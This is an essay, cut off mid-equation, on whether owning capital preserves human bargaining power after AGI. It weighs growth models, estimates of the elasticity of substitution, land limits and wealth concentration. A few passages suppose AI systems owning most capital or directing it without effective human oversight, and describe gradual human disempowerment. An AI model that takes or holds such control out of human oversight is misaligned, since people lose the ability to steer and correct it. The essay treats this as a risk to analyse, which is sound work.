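# Can Owning Capital Preserve Human Bargaining Power After AGI?

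## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that, together with robotics, can do essentially all the work that now earns people a wage. If AGI comes into wide use, wages may stop being most people's main source of income. People may also lose much of the influence they have because employers and governments need them. Most income would then go to the owners of capital, meaning machines, data centres, software, buildings and land, and the financial claims on them. Economists, AI researchers and essayists disagree about whether owning capital would still let people get favourable terms from firms, governments and the AI systems.

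In May 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that humans would lose their economic position to AI systems even if they started out owning all the capital. L Rudolf L, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024), argued that AGI would make it easier to buy results with money, while people without money would lose their main source of influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), described how humans could lose their hold on economies, cultures and states without any sudden AI takeover. Drago and Laine (who wrote the earlier essay as L Rudolf L), in *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), compared income from AI to oil income, which lets a government neglect its citizens. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel addressed inequality among humans in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December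 2025), arguing that without heavy redistribution nearly everything would end up with those who were richest at the time of the transition, or with their heirs. Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (June 2026), ranked redistribution schemes by how much control they give citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) is a critique of gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues.

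The question is whether owning capital can preserve human bargaining power if AGI arrives. When AGI will arrive is a separate question, and Trammell and Patel expressly make no claim about it. Luke Drago, in an earlier essay also called *The Intelligence Curse*, put the chance of AGI within twenty years above 90%. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose pooled answers gave a 25% chance that machines could do all human work by 2058. A person could accept either forecast and still give the same answer to the question here. The order of events matters more than the date, because people can demand protections more effectively while others still need their work.

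### Why labour gives people power now

The most familiar reason is pay. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Firms grow coffee, build houses and run clinics for people who can pay for them. Wages therefore not only support workers' households but also give ordinary people a large say in what the economy produces, without anyone having to organise or vote for it.

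Workers can also strike, which Trammell and Ho describe as people "switching off" their labour. The threat works because output falls until the two sides settle. A single worker with a scarce skill has a milder version of this power, since an employer who refuses her terms may lose her to a rival. L Rudolf L points out that a state also has to respond when an important sector strikes or part of the military threatens a coup, because its power rests on the cooperation of at least some of its population. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. A government that replaced all of them with machines would no longer need their consent.

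Korinek and Lockwood (2026) report in *The future of tax policy* that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of revenue and individual income taxes about 49%. Only about a fifth of individual income tax revenue comes from business and investment income. The rest (roughly 39% of total revenue) and payroll taxes together make up the 75%, though some of that is tax on retirement income.

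The dependence looks weaker in other rich countries if one counts only social security contributions and personal income tax. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), these supplied 25.5% and 23.7% of tax revenue in the average member country in 2023, together just under half. Some of that income tax falls on dividends and rent, but value-added tax supplied another 20.5%, and households pay much of it out of their wages. Corporate income tax supplied 11.9%. A government funded this way gains revenue when its citizens are healthy, skilled and employed, whatever its ministers think of them.

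None of this proves that labour is the main thing protecting people. L Rudolf L also lists moral change since the Enlightenment and the greater affluence of modern societies among the reasons states came to treat their citizens better. Trammell and Ho observe that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, who receive pensions even though they cannot strike. These transfers are real evidence against the bleakest view, but they come from societies in which most voters and taxpayers work, have worked or expect to, so they are weaker evidence about a society in which nobody's labour has much market value.

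### Capital, labour share, AGI and full automation

Trammell and Patel define capital as everything productive besides labour, including a barber's chair and scissors. The word also covers financial claims on productive things, such as shares, which entitle their holders to part of a firm's profits, and bonds, which pay interest. Money can buy capital but does not itself produce anything. L Rudolf L used "capital" in an essay to mean both capital goods and the money that can buy them, and later added a note because many readers had thought the word meant only money.

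The difference could matter a great deal to an owner. One reader of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argued on the forum LessWrong that investments of equal value today might fare very differently after AGI. Cash keeps its value only if central banks and everyone else still honour it. A nuclear power plant that supplies AI systems with electricity should be worth a lot, but the reader added that this assumes the company that owns the plant keeps ownership of it, and much of the debate is about that assumption.

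The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) uses an International Labour Organization series that counts wages, benefits, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that reflects their work. Statisticians have to estimate that last part because a self-employed plumber who owns a van, for example, earns partly from plumbing and partly from the van.

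Sources disagree about how stable the labour share has been. Kulveit and colleagues describe the US share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It is hard to call that stable, though both accounts put the recent level near 60%. Trammell and Patel say the capital share in the developed world has historically ranged from 20 to 40%. Workers still receive more than half of all income, so a labour share near zero would be far outside modern experience.

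Definitions of AGI vary in ways that affect the argument. Drago's earlier essay uses a common one, a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". That definition leaves some work at which AI does not outperform humans, and if production depends on that work, the people who do it could become very well paid. Trammell and Ho include full robotics in their definition, which rules out physical work as an obvious fallback for human workers.

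The economist Pascual Restrepo has a more exact version. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the amount completed of any type of work as

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power that the economy devotes to that work, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human labour. Where no machine can do the work at all, α is infinite. AGI is the point at which α has become finite for every type of work. Restrepo includes physical work by treating Q, where necessary, as a bundle of computing power and energy that also runs machinery.

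A finite cost can still be high. Suppose that a human therapist charges $100 an hour and that the computing power for an equally good AI therapist costs $500 an hour. The human therapist would keep her job even though AGI exists, until computing became cheap or plentiful enough to close the gap.

Full automation is a further step, reached when production no longer depends on human labour for any task. Trammell and Patel say it requires that every good and service, or a close substitute, be technically possible to automate, and that capital be abundant. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages, but a general strike would no longer stop anything essential. There could be a period of unknown length between the arrival of AGI and full automation in which computing power is scarce and workers keep some of their influence.

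### Income, leverage and control

Bargaining power is the ability to get favourable terms from others. Its three parts are income, leverage and control. Income is what a person can buy without relying on charity. Leverage is the ability to make others worse off by withholding or disrupting something they need. Control is the ability to decide what an asset, a firm or a state does.

A small shareholder can have income and practically no control. The two are easy to treat as one thing because a well-paid employee with a vote has some of each. Suppose someone owns $100,000 of shares in an AI company worth $1 trillion. If the company pays out 3% of its value a year, she receives $3,000 without working, and the payment may grow quickly if the company does. But she owns only one ten-millionth of the company, so her vote will almost never change a decision, and, as Trammell and Ho note, some shares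 carry no vote.

An ordinary shareholder has very little leverage. If she sells her shares, another investor buys them and the data centre keeps running, whereas when a worker walks out, the work stops until someone replaces her. Owners could in principle gain something like the power to strike if they could physically shut down the equipment they own, but an ordinary share doesn't give them that ability. The claim that capital can replace labour is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about income than as one about leverage.

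Leverage doesn't have to come from production. Trammell and Patel suggest that "real power" may consist in being either necessary for production or sufficient for destruction, and that the power to destroy might remain widespread after labour is no longer useful. Their critics doubt that this would protect anyone for long. Even so, people could lose their economic value without losing all leverage, so an argument that they will lose all leverage has to cover more than the labour market.

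Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of leverage and control, which can happen even while incomes rise. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for a more severe condition, in which humans cannot "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". By their definition, a population that lives comfortably but has no say over its future would be only partly disempowered.

### Whose power, and by what measure

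People who argue about capital after AGI are often answering different questions:

- Do some humans keep bargaining power?
- Do most humans keep it?
- Does humanity as a whole keep it against AI systems?

A small group of owners could remain powerful while everyone else lost out, so the success of some humans is little evidence that most will do well. Humanity's position relative to AI systems is a separate question, which depends on what all people hold together. Suppose people hold 5% of the world's wealth in total, and AI systems own the rest or direct it without effective human oversight. A few families might be richer than anyone alive today, but humanity as a whole would still have lost its economic position to AI systems.

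Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing these questions. L Rudolf L complains in an added note that readers took the essay to be mainly about inequality between humans, when its concerns included humanity's collective position. Trammell and Patel mostly ask how capital would be distributed among people. One reader of their essay objected, citing Millidge, that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, so the human share would fall to roughly zero. Kulveit and colleagues allow for both the danger that a few humans gain power over the rest and the danger that people in effect hand a great deal of power to AI systems. Capital could determine which humans are powerful after AGI even if owning it fails to keep humans as a group in charge.

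People's living standards are also easily confused with their share of income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 60. It then grows tenfold while the labour share falls to 10%. Workers now receive 100 units, two thirds more than before, while capital owners' income has risen from 40 to 900. Workers are better off in absolute terms but much worse off relative to capital owners. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI even though the labour share converges to zero. *Resolving the automation paradox* finds that even without AGI, automation that lowers a high labour share can raise wages under competitive conditions.

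Whether absolute wealth or relative share matters more depends on what a person wants. Absolute wealth matters more for food, housing and medicine. Several LessWrong readers told L Rudolf L that extreme abundance would probably meet such needs if humans stayed in control. He agreed, but added that something in culture, politics or incentives would also have to keep holding back despotism. Control depends far more on relative share. A shareholder whose holding doubles while everyone else's grows tenfold ends up with a smaller share of the votes, and others will outspend a lobby in the same position.

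The two measures are also connected. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay prosperous but lose economic influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. They describe how competition for scarce resources could lead from the first to the second. If AI systems can put land, energy and raw materials to more profitable use than people can, they may bid up their prices faster than human incomes grow. A household with more money than its grandparents had could then be unable to afford somewhere to live.

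## Growth models: what full automation does to wages and returns

A production function is an equation that gives an economy's output for any amounts of capital and labour. Economists can use one to work out how income would divide between workers and owners if capital became abundant. The split depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily firms can swap capital for labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 2% more capital per worker, σ is 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

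### How the elasticity divides income

The usual choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = A · [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital in production.

In a competitive market each unit of capital earns its marginal product, which is the output that one more unit adds. Differentiating the function gives a·A^ρ·(Y/K)^(1−ρ) for capital and (1 − a)·A^ρ·(Y/L)^(1−ρ) for labour. Multiplying these by K and L gives the total incomes of owners and workers, and dividing owners' income by workers' income leaves:

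capital share / labour share = (a/(1 − a)) · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and the owners' share rises as capital accumulates; when σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and their share falls. When σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant as capital accumulates, and economists call the production function Cobb–Douglas.

Suppose a is one third, A and L are both 1, and K/L starts at 1. Owners then receive a third of income. The table shows what happens if capital per worker rises a hundredfold.

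| Case | Capital share | Output | Wage | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, K/L = 1 | 33% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| K/L = 100, σ = 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.007 |
| K/L = 100, σ = 1 | 33% | 4.64 | 3.09 | 1.55 |
| K/L = 100, σ = 2 | 83% | 16.00 | 2.67 | 13.33 |

If capital grows a hundredfold and σ = 0.5, owners earn about 2% of what they earned before, because there are too few workers to use the capital. At σ = 2, the same increase leaves owners earning forty times what they earned before. Wages also quadruple, even though the labour share falls from 67% to 17%.

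Wages rise in every row because only the quantity of capital changes. Automation can also change a, by moving tasks from people to machines. If a rises from one third to two thirds while K/L stays at 1, the wage halves. If K/L is already 100 and σ is 1, the same change more than doubles the wage, from 3.09 to 7.18. Moving tasks to machines therefore lowers wages when machines are scarce and raises them when machines are plentiful, which is the mechanism behind the finding in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share can raise wages.

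### Estimates of the elasticity

Most historical evidence puts σ below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They estimated a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87 for the whole economy and rejected the Cobb–Douglas case. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019), in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. These averaged 0.9, but correcting for publication bias and for two common choices of data and method lowered the figure to 0.3.

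Newer estimates are closer to 1. *Resolving the automation paradox* fits the CES function to national data and gives an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries combined, though the second estimate's margin of error includes 1. Economists disagree a good deal about how far below 1 the elasticity has been, but few of these estimates support a value well above 1.

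Thomas Piketty made the question prominent by arguing in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that the accumulation of wealth raises the share of income going to owners. Rognlie (2015) objected in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* that this requires σ to be above 1 after subtracting depreciation, the value that capital loses each year. This is harder to meet than the same condition before depreciation, because the net return, which is all that owners can spend, falls proportionally faster than the gross return as capital accumulates. For example, if depreciation is 5% and the gross return falls by a third, from 15% to 10%, the net return halves, from 10% to 5%.

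Rognlie also traced the sources of the increase in capital income in the G7 countries between 1948 and 2010. Income from housing rose from about 3% to 9% of private income net of depreciation, while income from all other capital fell from 23% to 20%. The most plausible cause of the rise in housing income was that land had become scarcer and homes more expensive to build, which is close to the opposite of capital becoming abundant.

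In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel accept that Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that if σ had always been above 1, capital could have sustained growth by itself and each new technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, whereas growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. They claim that AI will raise σ, because extra hammers are of little use without more workers to hold them, while robots can work without people.

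This seems logically right to us, and it limits what the historical estimates can show. Those estimates cover machines that people had to operate, so they are good evidence that owners have needed workers so far, but weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do everything workers do.

Estimates for AI itself are only beginning to appear. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treats AI as a separate kind of capital that firms combine with a bundle of skilled labour and ordinary equipment. The estimated elasticity between AI and that bundle is about 0.89, which makes AI a mild complement to skilled workers and their equipment. Halving the price of AI in the model eventually raises output by 1%. Consumption rises by 1.8% for skilled workers, 0.7% for the entrepreneurs who own the firms,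 and 0.4% for less skilled workers.

We do not put much weight on this as a guide to AGI. In the part of the economy where the model includes AI, AI accounts for only about 2.4% of income. The paper's own series for AI hardware starts only in 2013, so the estimates use investment in computers and peripherals as a stand-in. For most of the period covered, few computers could do any skilled job from start to finish.

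Results in other models also depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), cheaper or better AI capital raises wages unless this elasticity exceeds a threshold, in which case it lowers them. Yango calls a value above the threshold empirically implausible, but the estimates behind that judgement also come from the pre-AGI economy.

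### When computers can do all the work

Restrepo doesn't have to guess σ because he assumes that AGI exists and computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price stays bounded. Hospitality, crafts, literature, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

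All bottleneck work is eventually automated in this model. If only people did some bottleneck job, the amount of it would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. Its price would rise until it exceeded the computing cost of automating the job, which is finite by the definition of AGI. People therefore can't keep some bottleneck work by specialising in it, in the way that a small country specialises when it trades with a large one. Some supplementary work may stay with people forever, because its price never rises enough to justify using computers.

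The next step is to express human skill in units of computing power. A person's compute-equivalent units are the computing power that it takes to replicate the most computationally demanding work they can do. Write H for the total over all workers whose skills compete with AI, Q for the economy's computing power, and v for the output that one more unit of computing power adds. In the long run output becomes:

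Y = v·(Q + H) + N

N is the output of workers who do supplementary work that computers have not taken over, and it has an upper limit. Human labour is now added to computing power, whereas in a Cobb–Douglas economy the two are multiplied, so that output is zero without labour. If Q is 99 times as large as H and we ignore N, a strike by every worker in the new economy would cut output by only 1%, and workers would have lost nearly all the leverage that a general strike gives them now.

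Workers would still earn wages. If replacing someone would take 10 units of computing power, an employer will pay up to 10·v for their work, where v is what one unit earns in a year. Those who do supplementary work earn less than the computing cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would automate it. Suppose v is $5,000. A hundred workers who each earn $50,000 then earn $5 million in total. If the economy has 1,000 units of computing power, computing also earns $5 million and the labour share is 50%. If computing power grows to 99,000 units and v stays the same, computing earns $495 million and the labour share falls to 1%, though each worker still earns $50,000.

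Restrepo gives figures for the scale involved. The world's computers could perform about 10^15 operations per second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and an estimated 10^21 in early 2023, a figure now well out of date. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains would come to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. The 2023 stock of computers would have to double between 16 and 23 times to match them. The labour share would already be below 1% at 10^30, far short of the 10^54 that one estimate gives as the long-run limit on computing. These calculations assume that an AI system would need as much computing power as a human brain to do a person's job, but it could need much more or much less.

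Wages need not stay flat either. In an extension of the model, AI systems also do research, which makes both computers and people more productive. If computing power grows by 20% a year and research gets harder at a certain rate, productivity might grow by 10%, wages by 10% and output by 30%. The labour share would still tend to zero, but workers would get richer faster than anyone has over a long period.

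### Whether workers end up better off

Restrepo expects that total wages will not fall, because some workers could always leave and set up a zone without AGI, where they would produce as much as they did before. A competitive economy already puts people where they add the most output, so these workers must add at least as much where they are, and their wages must be at least as high as they would be in the zone.

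This claim is about total wages, and individual workers can still lose. Much depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is algorithms, a new system can take over a kind of work at once. People whose work AI cannot yet do may earn large premiums, and have the bargaining power that comes with them, until the last of their tasks is automated.

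In *Discussion*, a published comment on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers much less certain. The model's comparison starts from an economy with no computers, but today's economy is already partly automated. We think this is a serious problem for the argument. A zone that copied today's economy would need its own computers, and AGI might make them too expensive. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when automation has mostly taken over workers' most expert tasks.

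They also criticise the assumption that computing power simply grows. By their figures, the annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They cite an analysis of computer vision suggesting that people would remain cheaper in many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If progress is slow enough, computing power might eventually stop growing, with people keeping much of their work.

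Some of this evidence is out of date. Luduvice and Pinheiro find that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by about 27% a year between 2013 and 2024, or 97% in total, so the slowdown in ordinary processors did not extend to AI chips. The discussants also cite a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%. The general point still holds that we cannot use a model that takes the growth of computing power as given to determine whether anyone will find that growth worth paying for.

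### Whether capital can keep accumulating

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, centres on that question. Investors build more capital only if the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting to consume. The labour share can approach zero only if the return stays above this hurdle however much capital accumulates. If the return drops below it, accumulation stops. The capital share might by then be 70% or 80%, but workers would still receive a substantial part of income.

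The CES function shows when the condition holds. If σ is 1 or less, the marginal product of capital falls towards zero as capital accumulates, so accumulation always stops. If σ is above 1, the marginal product never falls below a floor:

floor = A · a^(σ/(σ − 1))

With productivity A set to 1 and a = 1/3, the floor is about 3.7% if σ is 1.5, 11% if σ is 2 and 19% if σ is 3. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows what A, a or σ would be after AGI.

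Albrecht suggests that savers require 3–5% a year for waiting. If capital also loses 5% a year to wear, the required return before depreciation is 8–10%. A floor of 11% on returns exceeds this, so capital can accumulate forever. But AI hardware also loses value because better hardware replaces it. With total depreciation of 30% and a 3% reward for waiting, the required return is 33%, three times the floor. If the required return were 13.3%, accumulation in the earlier example would stop when K/L reached 100, with a capital share of 83%.

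We find the general condition convincing but the argument from obsolescence much less so. Hardware becomes obsolete because a dollar buys more computing power each year, which also raises the return on a dollar invested. Suppose that 25 points of the 33% hurdle come from a price that falls by a quarter each year. After four years, a unit of capital costs about 32% of its original price. If each unit still adds output worth at least 11% of that original price, the return per dollar is about 35%, which clears the hurdle. If progress stops, the price stops falling, but the loss from obsolescence also ends and the hurdle drops to 8%. Fast obsolescence can delay accumulation, but we doubt it could stop it permanently.

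Restrepo's model is a counterexample to Albrecht's further claim that labour becomes worthless if capital can replace it perfectly. In the model, computers can do everything, but people still earn the value of the computing power their work saves. Labour's share of income approaches zero only if computing power keeps growing relative to the workforce.

### Land and energy

A more lasting obstacle is that machines need inputs that investment cannot easily produce. Data centres and robot factories need land, energy and minerals. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earths as an input that could limit growth however much computing power there is. With a fixed amount of land, each extra machine would eventually add less output, and the return would fall towards the hurdle.

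Such a limit would restrain the income of people who own machines, but it would not necessarily help workers. Suppose that landowners always receive 20% of output, that the rest goes to workers and machine owners, and that machines are perfect substitutes for workers. An economy with 100 workers and no such machines produces 100 units, of which workers receive 80 and landowners 20. Adding machines that can do the work of 9,900 people raises output to about 3,981 units. Machine owners then receive 3,153 and landowners 796, while the workers' total falls from 80 to 32.

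The argument about a zone without AGI fails here because workers in the zone would have to compete with machines for land. Restrepo acknowledges this, but points out that combined wages and land rents would still rise, and that AGI should help expand the supply of energy and usable land. In the example, combined wages and rents rise from 100 to 828. This increase would help workers who own land but not those who rent it, so the argument supports owning assets rather than relying on higher wages.

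It isn't clear when this would start to matter. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at around 5%, or much higher with urban land included, and there is little sign of an increase. They expect the resource share to approach 100% if machines eventually fill the planet. Since capital here includes land, the capital share would stay as high as ever, but different owners would receive it.

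### Work that people want other people to do

Demand for human work could support the labour share even if machines can do everything. In an interview with Patel in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. His main examples are teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. The cap on wages in Restrepo's model may not apply to such work. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch. Thompson and colleagues doubt this for sport, where human struggle is much of what people pay to see.

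Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that spending will move towards this sector as people get richer. He relies on research that attributes over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to changing prices. He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but only by 21% if AI had. This shows that some buyers care who made a thing, but not that they would spend a fixed part of a vastly larger income on human work.

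Imas counts nearly 50 million US workers in the sector now. He claims only that the labour share will not shrink to zero, not that it will hold steady. Even a small share could mean high pay if the economy grew enough.

Trammell is more sceptical. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he agrees that some goods are "human-intrinsic", such as concerts by human performers. But he thinks labour has kept a high share of income mainly because production has required it, and robots would remove that requirement. In a comment on Imas's essay, he adds that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. Societies have since become hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers, presumably because people kept inventing other things to buy. AI would speed up invention, so what billionaires buy today is a poor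 guide to what people will buy when there are many more products.

We think Trammell's objection is strong against the claim that human services will keep a large share of income, but weaker against the claim that they will keep some. Performers are also an unusually favourable example for the objection, because a recording can replace most of what they do. Nobody has yet found a comparable substitute for a nurse or a childminder, and much will depend on whether people come to accept machines in those jobs.

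In either case, this kind of work would do much more to support people's incomes than their bargaining power. If therapists and musicians went on strike, their clients would miss them, but power stations and data centres would keep running. Their pay would also depend on the tastes of whoever had the money to hire them.

### Ownership and enforcement

These models predict how much income goes to capital, but most do not predict who receives it. In Restrepo's equations, the labour share falls equally whether every citizen owns an equal part of the computers, a few families own them all, or AI systems own themselves. Luduvice and Pinheiro divide capital income between entrepreneurs and skilled workers, but they fix the division in advance to match US survey data. A capital share near 100% could therefore accompany either widespread affluence or destitution for most people, depending on how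 ownership is distributed.

The models also assume that everyone is paid the market rate. A worker earns her marginal product because employers compete for her and then honour the contract. An investor receives a return because the firm pays its dividends and the courts would step in if it kept the money. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AGI firms could gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid their marginal product. The same power could be used against small shareholders, for example by issuing new shares that reduce the value of theirs, or by changing the law.

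This matters more in an automated economy than in the present one. Workers who are cheated today can strike, but striking would give them little leverage once human labour adds only 1% to output. Most people would then depend on returns from capital and be unable to defend those returns by withholding their labour.

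## Wealth models: which humans would own the capital

Some writers assume that people, rather than AI systems, will still own capital after AGI and that courts will still enforce their claims. These writers disagree about what would happen to the distribution of wealth. Some expect the present ranking of fortunes to stay fixed, some expect the gaps to keep widening, and others think everyone would be so rich that the distribution would hardly matter.

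### When money can buy talent

L Rudolf L begins his essay by pointing out that a rich buyer can now easily get a factory or a data centre but often struggles to get outstanding work. People without expertise in a field can't tell who is good at it, the best people are rare, and many of them care more about a discipline or a mission than about pay. His example was Jeff Bezos, who had $4.7 billion in 2000 but whose rocket company, Blue Origin, fell far behind SpaceX. One reader objected that SpaceX had never had less money than Blue Origin, and a revised version of the essay in *The Intelligence Curse* leaves the example out. The point holds without it, because investors already pay very high prices for a stake in what a few founders can do.

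AI would remove these obstacles and let money buy skilled work directly. Once an AI system has proved excellent at research, anyone who can pay for the computing power can run a copy. Competition between copies lowers the price, and each copy will work on whatever the buyer wants, within the limits of its training.

This would also remove the ways people without money have risen. Investors now need founders, but a venture fund that could run hundreds of AI-managed start-ups would have no reason to give a founder a share. AI systems would make the scientific discoveries. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek had influence partly because ideas of that quality were scarce, and with AI such ideas would no longer be rare. L Rudolf L expects politics to change least, since voters probably want human representatives and politicians write the rules. He doubts that governments would deliberately reduce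 wealth inequality, citing Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

Even his best case is a static society, something like a richer and more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well on income from AI, as Norwegians do on income from oil, but a person's importance depends on what they or their relatives owned or did before AGI.

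His main concern is that societies will have less reason to care about people whose work they don't need, and that those who already hold power will become harder to dislodge. Many readers took the essay as advice about personal saving, but its claim is about bargaining power, so evidence that small savers could live comfortably would not refute it.

The prediction that fortunes will freeze is easier to attack. One reader argued that when talent becomes cheap, value moves to whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity and rare earths, and that this will break up the existing elite. Railways are one precedent. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that most of the growth from railways went to people who traded the goods that trains carried, and little to railway owners or engineers. L Rudolf L answered that chip factories and power stations are capital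 too. His answer seems right for people who own nothing, because new bottlenecks would change which owners are rich without helping anyone else become an owner. The bottlenecks are a more serious problem for a small investor who has bought the wrong assets.

### From unequal wealth to unequal income

Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published on Astral Codex Ten, restates the case that shares of wealth would stagnate. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and each person's share of the total stays the same. Trammell and Patel expect a less stable outcome.

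The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. Income is more equal because many people who own nothing earn a wage. If wages shrank to a negligible part of income and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth, with a Gini of about 0.75.

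But people hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, usually a home, and a modest house does not help make chips, robots or energy. Company shares stand to gain much more from automation, and their ownership is far more concentrated than wealth as a whole. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at, say, 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return from then on. The coefficient would be 0.95 if 5% of people shared all the income equally and the rest received none. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, but the highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

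### Saving, returns and risk

Inequality would keep growing after that if some owners saved more than others. Suppose two fortunes of $1 million each earn 10% a year. One owner reinvests the whole return and the other spends half of it. After 50 years they have about $117 million and $11.5 million, a tenfold difference. After 100 years they have about $13.8 billion and $132 million, roughly a hundredfold difference. Falling returns now limit how far fortunes can diverge, and full automation would remove that limit.

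By the same arithmetic, an owner who started with $100,000 and reinvested everything would overtake the millionaire who spends half in about 50 years, so starting positions aren't necessarily permanent. But households can save only what is left after paying for food and housing. Suppose households with no wages or benefits each need $50,000 a year and earn 10% on their capital. They break even at $500,000, and small differences in starting wealth near that point can lead to very different outcomes. A household that starts with $400,000 runs out of money in the seventeenth year, while one that starts with $600,000 has about $12 million after 50 years.

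Trammell told Patel in June 2026 that some people would keep saving even after becoming enormously rich, because they want to explore the universe, for example, or spread their beliefs. They would save the most and eventually own the most. Imas replied that people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration and then spend it, as the industrialists who built libraries did. But he had no answer to the point that a few exceptions might be enough, and they would be, because their wealth would compound. Trammell thinks such people have always existed but have not taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel added that it was hard to invest in the whole economy before index funds existed, and most investors missed the few companies that produced most of the growth.

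The other source of divergence is that the rich earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest US university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, probably because they could hire better managers and had a wider choice of investments. Many new firms also grow fastest while they are private and ordinary investors can't buy their shares. Today that growth makes some founders and early employees newly rich, but firms that AI systems start and run would have no human founders. If a few people owned nearly everything, firms would also have little reason to bear the cost of a stock market listing to reach everyone else's savings.

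AI could also have the opposite effect, by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Trammell himself guessed in the June interview that investing in the whole economy will keep getting easier in the long run. The argument from saving is therefore stronger than the argument from returns, and it is sufficient on its own.

How much risk people take also affects who ends up owning the capital. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. For a bet that wins 60% of the time and pays an amount equal to the stake, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth. Over 100 such bets, wealth typically grows about 7.5-fold. Someone who stakes 5% each time typically ends up with 2.4 times the original sum, and someone who stakes half typically keeps only about 3% of it, even though every bet is favourable. Trammell and Patel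 argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. They recommend even more risk to people who want to catch up from far behind, but warn that it will probably ruin them, so a household that lives on its capital can hardly follow this advice.

### What formal models find

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, worked out how automation affects the concentration of wealth. In their model every household faces a constant yearly risk p of losing its whole fortune, for example because an heir squanders it, and then starts again with only its wages. In the long run

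r − ρ = p · γ · S

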